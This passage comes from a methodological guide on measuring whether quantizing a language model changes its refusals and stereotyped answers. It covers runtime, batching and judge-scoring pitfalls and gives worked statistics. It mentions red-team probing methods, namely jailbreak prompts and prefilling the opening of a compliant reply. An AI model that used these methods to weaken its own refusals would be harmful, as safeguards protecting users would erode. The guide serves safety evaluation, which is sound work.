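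Two runtimes can still produce different outputs after you correct their defaults. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, FP16 can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but nothing between them. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because each result rounds back down, but adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. Runtimes divide up their sums in different ways, and a tiny discrepancy can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close.

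When Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching, which lets an engine reuse its work on the opening of a prompt, accuracy on the science test GPQA changed by between 0 and 3.5 points, or at most seven of 198 questions. No numerical optimization they tested consistently raised or lowered scores, so a tester can't measure the gap between two runtimes once and subtract it from later results.

Kaya made 16-bit, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M files for a second runtime, llama.cpp, and compared the quantized files with the 16-bit one in that runtime. The 16-bit versions in the two runtimes differed by 2.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, both within noise. But the estimated effect of Q4_K_M on Qwen2.5-3B was only 1.2 points, so the difference between runtimes could easily have obscured it in a comparison across them.

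Hardware mattered less than the engine in the tests by Pape and colleagues. Moving from NVIDIA's H100 processors to the L40 changed no GSM8K score by more than one point, while the gap between engines remained as large as 17.2 points. If the 16-bit original does not fit on the machine that will run the 4-bit copy, the tester can therefore compare both builds on a larger machine, then rerun the 4-bit build on the smaller one to confirm that its results carry over.

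**Tool calls.** Runtimes differ even more in how they handle tools, because each runtime must insert the tool descriptions into the prompt and extract the call from the model's reply. Tang and Zheng sent the same kind of request to four runtimes. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran, though llama.cpp accepted it with the same weights. vLLM rejected it until they added two launch options, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text. Their test program saved each rejection as a reply without a tool call, so an analysis that missed this would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0%. Testers should save error codes separately from replies and use the same parser for both builds.

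Readers can seldom check these details in published audits. Pape and colleagues found that, among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named the inference engine. Some of the disagreement between audits of quantized models may therefore come from unreported differences in engine.

### Batching

Servers usually process several requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this affects refusal. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts one at a time and in batches of up to 32, with greedy decoding. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on capability questions changed.

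Scoring errors accounted for much of this apparent evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. The others were artifacts, such as reworded refusals that the scorer failed to recognize. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it depends on one person's judgement. A larger test with 15 models also found no special weakness in refusal. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels, and 159 changes went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

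The rate varied from zero to 2.39% between models. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also tended to have more changed safety labels (a correlation of 0.91), so a tester can screen a model by comparing its raw text before scoring it.

Kadadekar then reran 55 of the unstable cases in vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic), 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, which are designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, no labels or text changed. This difference shows that the arithmetic caused the label changes on this setup. But 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes a label, because the cases were chosen for their instability.

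In another experiment, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the result. The experiment found no overall effect, but could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards compliance, which is a reason to repeat the test. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

A corrected rate of 0.16% is small compared with the shifts of 6 to 10 points that Kaya found at 4 bits. Batching matters more when a test set consists mostly of borderline prompts, or when a tester runs the baseline one prompt at a time and the quantized build on a busy server. Both builds should run at the batch setting that users will get. If a handful of prompts would decide the result, the comparison is worth repeating with batch-invariant kernels.

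### Models released only in 4-bit form

Some developers no longer publish a 16-bit original. NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) describes an early case, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights were released in MXFP4. More recent examples are much larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token. Moonshot released the experts in MXFP4, and according to hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, no higher-precision version exists. DeepSeek lists its V4 chat models with experts in 4-bit floating point and most other weights in 8-bit.

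The developer's own release is the right baseline for these models. NVIDIA reports that Kimi K3's training used MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward. Developers generally teach refusal during or after that stage, so Kimi K3 probably learned to refuse with its weights and activations already rounded. Comparing a later conversion with the release can show whether the conversion changed anything, but not what the original rounding did.

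DeepSeek also publishes 8-bit base versions of the V4 models, which could be mistaken for higher-precision originals. They are a poor baseline because they lack the chat training of the released chat models, so any difference in refusal would mostly reflect that training.

NVIDIA's (2026) build of Kimi K3 is an example of a later conversion. It changes the experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4, another 4-bit floating-point format, and rounds attention weights from 16 bits to 8. NVIDIA compared the build with Moonshot's release on six benchmarks covering reasoning, coding, tool use and long contexts, and every score was within one percentage point. None of the benchmarks covers refusal. NVIDIA's suggested launch command also sets an 8-bit KV cache, turns on prefix caching and loads a runtime patch. Someone who ran this command and compared the replies with those of the original on another server would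 be testing all these changes together.

A tester who needs a baseline in a second runtime can look for a conversion that repackages the weights without rounding them again. For example, hudabey converted Kimi K3's experts for llama.cpp by rearranging their bytes, which keeps every 4-bit value intact. Otherwise, a tester can expand the 4-bit weights to BF16. An MXFP4 weight is one of a few small numbers multiplied by a power of two, and BF16 can store practically all such values exactly. The expanded file can also be the source for an 8-bit control, but for Kimi K3 it would be about 5.6 TB. An easier substitute for the 8-bit control is to rerun the release with a small change that shouldn't matter, such as switching off prefix caching, and count the changed labels.

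Some builds run only with certain settings. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a conversion of an earlier Moonshot model for AMD processors, crashes in vLLM unless the user disables CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying recorded operations. The baseline should then run without CUDA graphs too, because disabling them changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points in tests by Pape and colleagues.

### How many labels change at 8 bits

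Kaya's study shows why the 8-bit control is worth including. It covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them. In one condition, each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the start of a compliant reply, and Kaya tested whether the model continued it. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the reply from the beginning.

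Kaya first regenerated 100 replies with the same 16-bit weights, for two of the models. All were identical to the originals, so the runtime added no noise. The 8-bit builds' likelihood on reference text was almost unchanged, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals token for token. The table gives the results for replies that had already begun compliantly. Positive shifts mean more harmful output.

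| Model | Labels changed at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits (points) | Labels changed at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

At 8 bits, up to a tenth of the labels changed, but the rates stayed within noise. Many of these replies have narrow margins, so small errors flip their labels in both directions and the changes mostly cancel out.

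Without the control, a tester might read Llama-3.2-3B's 18.5% churn at 4 bits as serious damage. But more than half as many labels changed at 8 bits, and when Kaya turned on sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same churn at 4 bits, but 68 prompts moved towards harmful output and only 33 moved away. A tester needs the paired shift, rather than churn, to tell these two cases apart.

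The 8-bit build also helps detect setup errors. If it shifts the rate by several points, the cause is most likely a mismatch in the template, the decoding or the runtime, and the tester should check for one before attributing the shift to quantization. Small shifts are harder to interpret. Kaya's Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 points less often than its baseline, a difference that was significant on its own but not after correction for the number of tests. The 8-bit build in the other runtime showed no such drop.

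### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya found one clear shift at 4 bits in each condition, each in a different model. When the reply had already begun compliantly, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful output for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% at 16 bits. This shift was larger when humans labeled the outputs. Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often at 4 bits, as described earlier, while its 8-bit build stayed within 1.3 points of the original.

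Neither model shifted clearly in the other condition, and Qwen3-4B did not shift clearly in either. Pooled across the three models, the first condition had no significant effect, so an audit that reported only an average would have missed these differences between the models.

A tester who finds a suspicious shift should also confirm it on new prompts, because effects that stand out in a first look are often partly luck. Kaya first noticed the jailbreak effect on 200 development prompts, where Llama-3.2-3B complied 14.5 points less often at 4 bits and Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often. On 400 new prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's shift shrank to 10.3 points, while Qwen3-4B's shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction.

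### Would any error of the same size do it?

A 4-bit build is one of countless ways to change a model's weights by the same amount. If all of them would have made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant, the results from one 4-bit build would be a good guide to those from another. Kaya tested this idea with the shuffled, random and reversed errors mentioned earlier.

For every quantized weight table W, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, which is the rounded values minus the originals, and built 16-bit models with altered versions of that error. The earlier example group, with weights 0.02, −0.06, 0.11 and 0.70, has errors of −0.02, −0.04, −0.01 and 0. The table shows what each control would do to those four weights and how the real models shifted. The Qwen2.5-3B column covers replies that had already begun compliantly, and the Llama-3.2-3B column covers jailbreak prompts.

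| Build | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B shift (points) | Llama-3.2-3B shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0, −0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounded values stored at 16 bits (W + E) | 0, −0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Sign-flipped error (W − E) | 0.04, −0.02, 0.12, 0.70 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | For example 0.01, −0.06, 0.07, 0.68 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
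| Gaussian noise of equal size, three versions | Random | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | 0.01, −0.08, 0.105, 0.70 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | −0.02, −0.14, 0.09, 0.70 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

One control build stores the 4-bit build's rounded weights at 16 bits, so it doesn't use the runtime's 4-bit code. It reproduced both shifts, so that code was not responsible. On the first 150 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B's version had shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the 4-bit build, and Kaya had to run all 562 prompts to see that the two builds agreed.

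Gaussian noise of the same size as the quantization error tests whether any disturbance that large would push the model the same way. Shuffling is a closer match because it keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights and changes only which weight receives which error. Across all six versions, the average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Both are close to zero and much smaller than the real shifts, so the size of the error alone doesn't explain the direction in which quantization moves the model.

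The sign-flipped build gives every weight an error of the same size as in the real build, but in the opposite direction. Flipping the signs reversed both estimated shifts, which should have stayed about the same if they had depended only on which weights were disturbed and by how much. Neither reversed shift was significant by itself, but each differed clearly from the real build's.

Halving and doubling the error tests whether the shift grows with the error, as it should if the error causes it. The shift grew almost linearly in both models. The builds with doubled error lost much more general quality, so the builds with halved error are better evidence.

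The evidence that the specific rounding error mattered is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and up to a third of the real shift may not reverse when the sign is reversed. Six random versions per model are also too few to describe the full range of outcomes.

An individual build can refuse less often than the original even when the average change across builds is near zero. One version of Llama-3.2-3B with Gaussian noise complied with jailbreak prompts 6.5 percentage points more often than the original, so random error alone can weaken refusal.

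A routine release test should always include the rerun and the 8-bit build as controls. It can omit matched perturbations, which are a research tool. They help explain why a build shifted, but a shifted build needs attention whatever the cause.

### Why bits per weight and likelihood were poor guides

Kaya's results give little evidence that lower precision or a larger likelihood loss goes with a larger shift, so testers have little reason to concentrate on builds with either. The table gives the likelihood loss on harmless replies, described earlier, in nats per token. The shifts are for the same conditions as in the previous table.

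| Format | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Shift, Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Likelihood loss, Llama-3.2-3B | Shift, Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 | 0.026 | – |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Mixed 4- and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 | 0.028 | – |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
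| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the mixed build, which kept some tables at 6 bits, had the largest estimated shift, although MXFP4 used the fewest bits. The build with groups of 32 shifted towards harmful output, while Q4_K_M, also at exactly 5.00 bits per weight, did not.

On Llama-3.2-3B, builds with similar loss shifted by different amounts. MXFP4 had both the largest loss and the largest shift, but AWQ and the default 4-bit build have the same number of bits and nearly the same loss, and only the default build shifted. The six random controls are stronger evidence, because they all lost between 0.061 and 0.069 nats per token while their shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

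Part of the reason is that bits per weight and likelihood loss describe how much a build has changed, but not whether its refusal rate has risen or fallen.

Comparing whole error patterns didn't help much either. Kaya measured the cosine similarity between each quantizer's error and the default 4-bit error. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ scored 0.32 and shifted in the same direction as the default build, but only half as far. MXFP4's error was almost unrelated, at 0.07, yet it shifted further in the same direction. Kaya did not run a benchmark of ordinary tasks, so the study doesn't show whether one would have predicted the shifts better. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit build with its own original.

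## Measuring refusal in both directions and scoring the replies

Even when two builds run under matched settings, the result depends on which prompts the tester chooses and how the tester labels the replies. Either choice can hide a real change or show one that isn't there.

### Harmful requests, from blatant to borderline

Most safety tests start with plainly harmful requests. AdvBench, which supplied 100 of Kadadekar's prompts, phrases each request as a direct command. HarmBench has 400 requests, sorted by type of harm. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten earlier collections into 44 topics and found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. A build that had lost its refusals only on self-harm could still get a good overall score on such a collection. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each topic, so every topic has equal weight. But ten requests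 are too few to compare two builds on a single topic, because one changed label moves that topic's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

Models can refuse a request in one wording and fulfil it in another, so Xie and colleagues also rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages. Kaya found no sign in three models that quantization affects such rewordings differently from the original wording, although the test could have missed a difference of about five points. A tester with a limited budget can reasonably start with the original wording and spend the rest on harder prompts.

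Evaluations need harder prompts because a moderate loss of safety may not show up on prompts that the baseline model almost always refuses. Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the same 562 harmful requests with zero, two or eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied. The model produced harmful content more often as the number of supplied tokens increased.

| Tokens supplied | Harmful replies at 16 bits | Harmful replies at 4 bits | Shift (points) |
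|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 4.3% | +2.7 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 17.6% | +6.8 |
| 8 | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 |

With none of the reply's opening tokens supplied, the 4-bit build's rate of harmful replies was 2.7 percentage points higher. In a set of 100 prompts, that would be about three more harmful replies, which a tester could dismiss as noise. With two tokens supplied, the increase was more than twice as large. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own opening, it complied with only 0.4% of the requests at 16 bits, and one label changed at 4 bits. That result is weak evidence about whether its refusals had become weaker.

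Supplying the opening of the model's reply is a way to probe it, but few real users do this. Jailbreak prompts are more realistic, and if the baseline fulfils many of them, the test can show refusals either rising or falling after quantization. A good suite includes blatantly harmful prompts to detect severe damage and harder prompts that the baseline refuses only some of the time. The final comparison should use harder prompts that the tester has not already experimented with.

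### Harmless lookalikes

The suite needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to show whether a build that complies less has become better at recognising harm or just more cautious. XSTest has 250 of these, such as questions about how to kill a stuck computer process. WildJailbreak, the source of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, also includes 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table gives the percentage-point change in refusals from 16 to 4 bits in Kaya's tests. For the harmful prompts, a refusal is any reply that did not fulfil the request.

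| Model | Harmful jailbreak prompts | XSTest | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

If Kaya had used only XSTest as the harmless set, Llama-3.2-3B would have appeared to refuse far more harmful requests at no cost. The cost appeared only in harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones. The harmless set should therefore match the harmful set in style as well as in topic. In Qwen3-4B the clearest change was on the harmless side, where the 4-bit build answered 21 jailbreak-style requests that the original had refused and refused only three that the original had answered. For a user this is an improvement, but it could also be an early sign of weaker refusal in general. (Kaya did not register the tests on harmless jailbreak-style prompts in advance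 or correct them for multiple comparisons.)

Signal detection theory provides a way to combine the two sides. It separates how well a system tells two groups apart from how readily it responds to either. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya's jailbreak-style results give z(0.550) − z(0.095) = 1.44 at 16 bits and z(0.652) − z(0.152) = 1.42 at 4 bits. The 4-bit build separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original did, and it refused more of both. The calculation is rough, because Kaya counted partial compliance as compliance on harmful prompts and partial refusal as refusal on harmless ones.

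### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tester gives 400 harmful prompts to a baseline and a quantized build and sorts the pairs of replies as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Quantized build refuses | Quantized build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline refuses | 290 | 30 | 320 |
| Baseline complies | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

All four measures come from these counts.

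| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 320 / 400 and 300 / 400 | 80% and 75% |
| Paired shift | (10 − 30) / 400 | −5 points |
| Churn | (30 + 10) / 400 | 10% |
| Conditional flip rate | 30 / 320 | 9.4% |

A negative shift here means fewer refusals. Kaya's main results count harmful or compliant replies instead, so a positive shift there is worse.

The conditional flip rate is incomplete as a headline figure because it measures how many of the original model's refusals the quantized build lost but excludes the refusals it gained.

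The conditional flip rate is also above zero when only noise has changed. Suppose both builds always refuse 288 of the 400 prompts, always comply with 48, and independently have a 50% chance of refusing each of the other 64. On average, the baseline refuses 32 of those 64, for a total of 320 refusals. The quantized build complies with 16 of those 32 and refuses 16 that the baseline answered. The shift is zero and the churn is 8%, but the conditional flip rate is 16 / 320, or 5%.

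Kaya's data contain cases of both problems. At 16 bits, Llama-3.2-3B left 220 of 400 jailbreak prompts unfulfilled. The 4-bit build fulfilled 13 of those 220, a conditional flip rate of 5.9%, but it was much more cautious overall because it stopped fulfilling 54 prompts that the 16-bit model had fulfilled. In the test with eight tokens supplied, Kaya's figures imply a conditional flip rate of about 13% for the same model at 4 bits and 6% at 8 bits, although neither build clearly changed the rate of harmful replies.

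A tester can make the same mistake when choosing prompts. A tester should select whole sets or categories of prompts, never individual prompts by the label the baseline received in the comparison itself. If a tester drops the 80 prompts that the baseline answered, because it had no refusal there to lose, the baseline's refusal rate on the remaining 320 is 100% by construction, and the coin-tossing build appears to have lost 5% of its refusals.

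A conditional flip rate should be reported with the paired shift and the 8-bit control's own flip rate. It is still useful for finding prompts that a person should read.

### Stereotypes in answers that refusal tests do not cover

A quantized model can keep refusing as before and still lose other behaviour it learned in training. BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, includes many questions that omit the information needed to answer them. One might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which was bad with computers, where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

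Rath and Maliakkal asked three models 12,148 such questions at five precisions. They asked each question five times with different random seeds, for a total of 911,100 answers. They then took the questions on which a model never chose the stereotype at 16 bits and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer at lower precision.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
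|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits and the most newly stereotyped questions, so perplexity was again a poor guide.

The percentages of newly stereotyped questions are conditional flip rates and count only losses. Among questions that had mostly drawn stereotyped answers at 16 bits, the share of such answers fell from about 96% to 71% at 3 bits. Losses still outnumbered these gains. Across all questions and models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

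A single stereotyped answer out of five is enough to count a question as newly stereotyped, but stray answers explain very little of the result at 3 bits. Across all of Phi-3.5-mini's previously unbiased questions, 19.5% of the answers were stereotyped. Only 21.1% of those questions became newly stereotyped, so the newly stereotyped ones must have drawn stereotyped answers about nine times out of ten on average. The evidence at 4 bits is weaker, but the rates there are still several times those at 8 bits. Rath and Maliakkal used plain rounding, so GPTQ or AWQ could give different results.

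The usual BBQ score can miss changes of this kind. As *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, the score for ambiguous questions is

(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

Suppose that out of 100 answers a baseline gives 5 stereotyped, 5 anti-stereotyped and 90 "unknown", and a quantized build gives 15, 15 and 70. Both score zero, although the quantized build guesses three times as often. A tester should therefore report the share of "unknown" answers next to the score. It also helps to repeat the test with different prompt wordings. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) uses five, so that an apparent effect of quantization does not depend on a single wording.

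Averages over social groups can hide changes too. In a study of 50 quantized models, Hua and colleagues found that on one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased in cases where the overall score did not change significantly. On BBQ, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in one 4-bit build, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in another. Across all models, the average changes for these groups were only −1.1 and +1.6 points. The two extremes come from many combinations of group and build, and some changes would have been large by chance. They are a reason to look at groups separately, but they do not show that quantization generally favours one group over another.

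In BBQ, a model chooses among prewritten answers. *StereoTales* (2026) examines 23 models in 10 languages. It argues that tests like BBQ are nearly saturated (Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ) and that models may still produce stereotypes when they write freely. It also finds that these stereotypes vary with the language of the prompt, so an English test covers only some of them.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, applied this idea to quantized models. Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of harmful requests at every precision from 16 bits down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Its over-refusal on XSTest stayed near 33% and its BBQ accuracy near 97%. Ferrara also gave the model open-ended requests in eight languages that left room for a stereotype without requiring one. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, the share with stereotypes barely changed, at 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at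 1 bit. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, found stereotypes in fewer replies, but its rate nearly doubled as precision fell, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%.

Ferrara treats the rise as provisional for this reason. The large judge's figures also begin at 4 bits, so they give no stereotype rate for the 16-bit original. A second set of prompts gives better evidence of an effect at very low precision. On these prompts, the rate of biased continuations rose between 4 and 2 bits, from 13.5% to 23.0% by the large judge's labels and from 3.5% to 21.9% by the small judge's. The study gives strong evidence that refusal tests miss stereotypes in open-ended text, but weaker evidence that ordinary 4-bit quantization causes them. If a quantized model will write open-ended text, particularly in several languages, its test suite should include a small set of open-ended prompts and compare the results with the original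 model's, as with any other measure.

### Keyword rules

Keyword rules, which search for stock phrases such as "I cannot help", are fast and consistent, but they don't measure how much help a reply gives. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilling a request if it gives substantial help, even after an apology or a warning. By their definition, a reply that begins "Sure, here is" and then offers nothing useful is a refusal. A keyword rule is likely to misclassify both kinds of reply. In the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from Kadadekar's keyword rule and judge model differed by 65 percentage points.

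A scoring error that is the same in both builds largely cancels out of the paired shift. But quantization can change how a model words its refusals. Kadadekar found that builds with larger losses of refusal also opened their refusals in more varied ways (a correlation of 0.78 in absolute value). The study combined this feature with three similar ones into a screening score. The score flagged all ten builds with hidden or nearly hidden damage and left 23 of the 45 quantized builds in a low-risk group. Part of that success may be circular, because the loss of refusals was measured with a keyword rule, which will miss refusals in unfamiliar wording. More varied wording can therefore look like a loss by itself.

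If the content-based definition counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal, a damaged build that produces nonsense will appear very safe. Kaya's judge therefore used four labels: complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent. The incoherent label is useful because quantized builds can fail in this way. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to end its reply and invented the user's next message, which happened in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts and never in the original model.

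### How far to trust a judge

Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels to compare judge designs. After fine-tuning on such labels, small judges of about 7 billion parameters agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did. That may be enough to rank models whose refusal rates are far apart, but a quantized build often differs from its original by only a few points, so the judge's errors matter more.

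Researchers often check one judge against another. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 items and found 89.9% agreement with the first judge, ranging from 98.0% on stereotype questions to 73.8% on questions about popular misconceptions. Agreement on jailbreak prompts was 86.1%.

Raw agreement can be high by chance. If two judges each label 95% of replies as refusals at random, they will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

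κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two random judges had agreed on 91% of replies, kappa would be only 0.05.

Kadadekar reports a kappa of 0.873, which is probably too high. Together with 89.9% agreement, it implies chance agreement of only about 20%. But each task had just two labels, so two judges who agree this often would agree at least half the time by chance. The low figure probably comes from pooling four tasks that share no labels. Within a single task, 89.9% agreement gives a kappa of at most about 0.80. Testers should therefore calculate kappa separately for each task.

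*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of misleading agreement. The researchers translated replies into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same label every time. When the Command-A model judged whether advice in fields such as finance was safe, its labels matched 98.7% of the time. But it gave almost every reply the same label, so Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. All six judges were far more consistent when judging whether replies refused violent and other plainly harmful requests, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99. A tester can therefore rely more on a judge for blatant requests than for the mild or ambiguous ones where quantization is most likely to change a model's replies.

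Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on replies to attacks against four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels, so adding more judges would not have corrected these errors. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B to plain harmful requests and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

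These figures overstate how badly judges perform in ordinary use. The researchers sent a reply to human labellers only if another automatic judge had marked it as harmful, which removed the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The labellers considered 1,437 of the remaining 6,642 replies harmful. So the study mostly shows that judges do badly on replies that look harmful, though the results of many comparisons depend on those replies.

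### Replies that stop too early

Kaya compared judge and human labels on replies that began with eight supplied tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B, 21.1% of replies were harmful according to the judge and 38.3% according to the human labels. Much of the gap arose because Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, a limit that 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached. Many of those replies opened with something like a refusal, started to comply and were then cut off. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas the human labeling also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two sets of labels disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

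The gap also differed between the builds. The 21.1% and 38.3% are averages over the 16-bit and 4-bit replies, and Kaya reports the shift under both kinds of label, so we can calculate each build's rate.

| Label source | Harmful at 16 bits | Harmful at 4 bits | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 |
| Human, weighted | About 29% | About 48% | +19.4 |

The judge undercounted harm by about 11 points in the original model and 24 points in the 4-bit build, which made the increase in harm look much smaller. The human estimate of the increase is imprecise, with a 95% interval from +6.0 to +33.4 points, but the judge's scores also show an increase.

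Truncation does not seem to have created the shift. When Kaya tripled the limit to 384 tokens for 150 of the prompts, the judged shift rose from 4.0 to 6.0 points. Still, a tester can avoid most truncation problems by allowing longer replies and recording how many reach the limit in each build. If long replies are impractical, the tester should tell both the judge and the human labellers how to treat a reply that breaks off just after it begins to comply.

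### When the judge makes more errors on one build

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) states the general rule, which comes from epidemiology: the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's errors differ between the two groups, and overall accuracy does not reveal this. Two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly compliant replies that the judge labels as compliant, and specificity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. If a build complies at a true rate θ, the judge will report

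judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a baseline build and a quantized build each comply with 20% of harmful requests, and the judge's specificity is 95% for both. The quantized build adds more disclaimers, which cause the judge to miss more of its compliant replies, so sensitivity is 90% for the baseline and 70% for the quantized build. The measured compliance rates are then 22% for the baseline and 18% for the quantized build, which makes the quantized build look 4 points safer even though both comply equally often.

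This kind of error is plausible because judges respond to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If a quantized build apologises more often before complying, judges could rate it as safer than it is.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled, and uses them to correct the judged rate. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

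θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With each build's own sensitivity, the formula recovers 20% for both. If the tester uses the average sensitivity of 80% for both builds, the formula gives 22.7% and 17.3%, and the false difference grows from 4 to 5.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same risk in model comparisons, because a correction's assumptions may not hold equally well for both models.

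### A procedure for labelling

People usually cannot label every reply, so the tester has to choose the replies for which human labels will be most useful. Kaya's method is a sound basis for the following steps.

1. Run the judge on every reply without telling it which build wrote the reply. Remove file names, build names and any special formatting marks that could reveal the source or confuse the judge.
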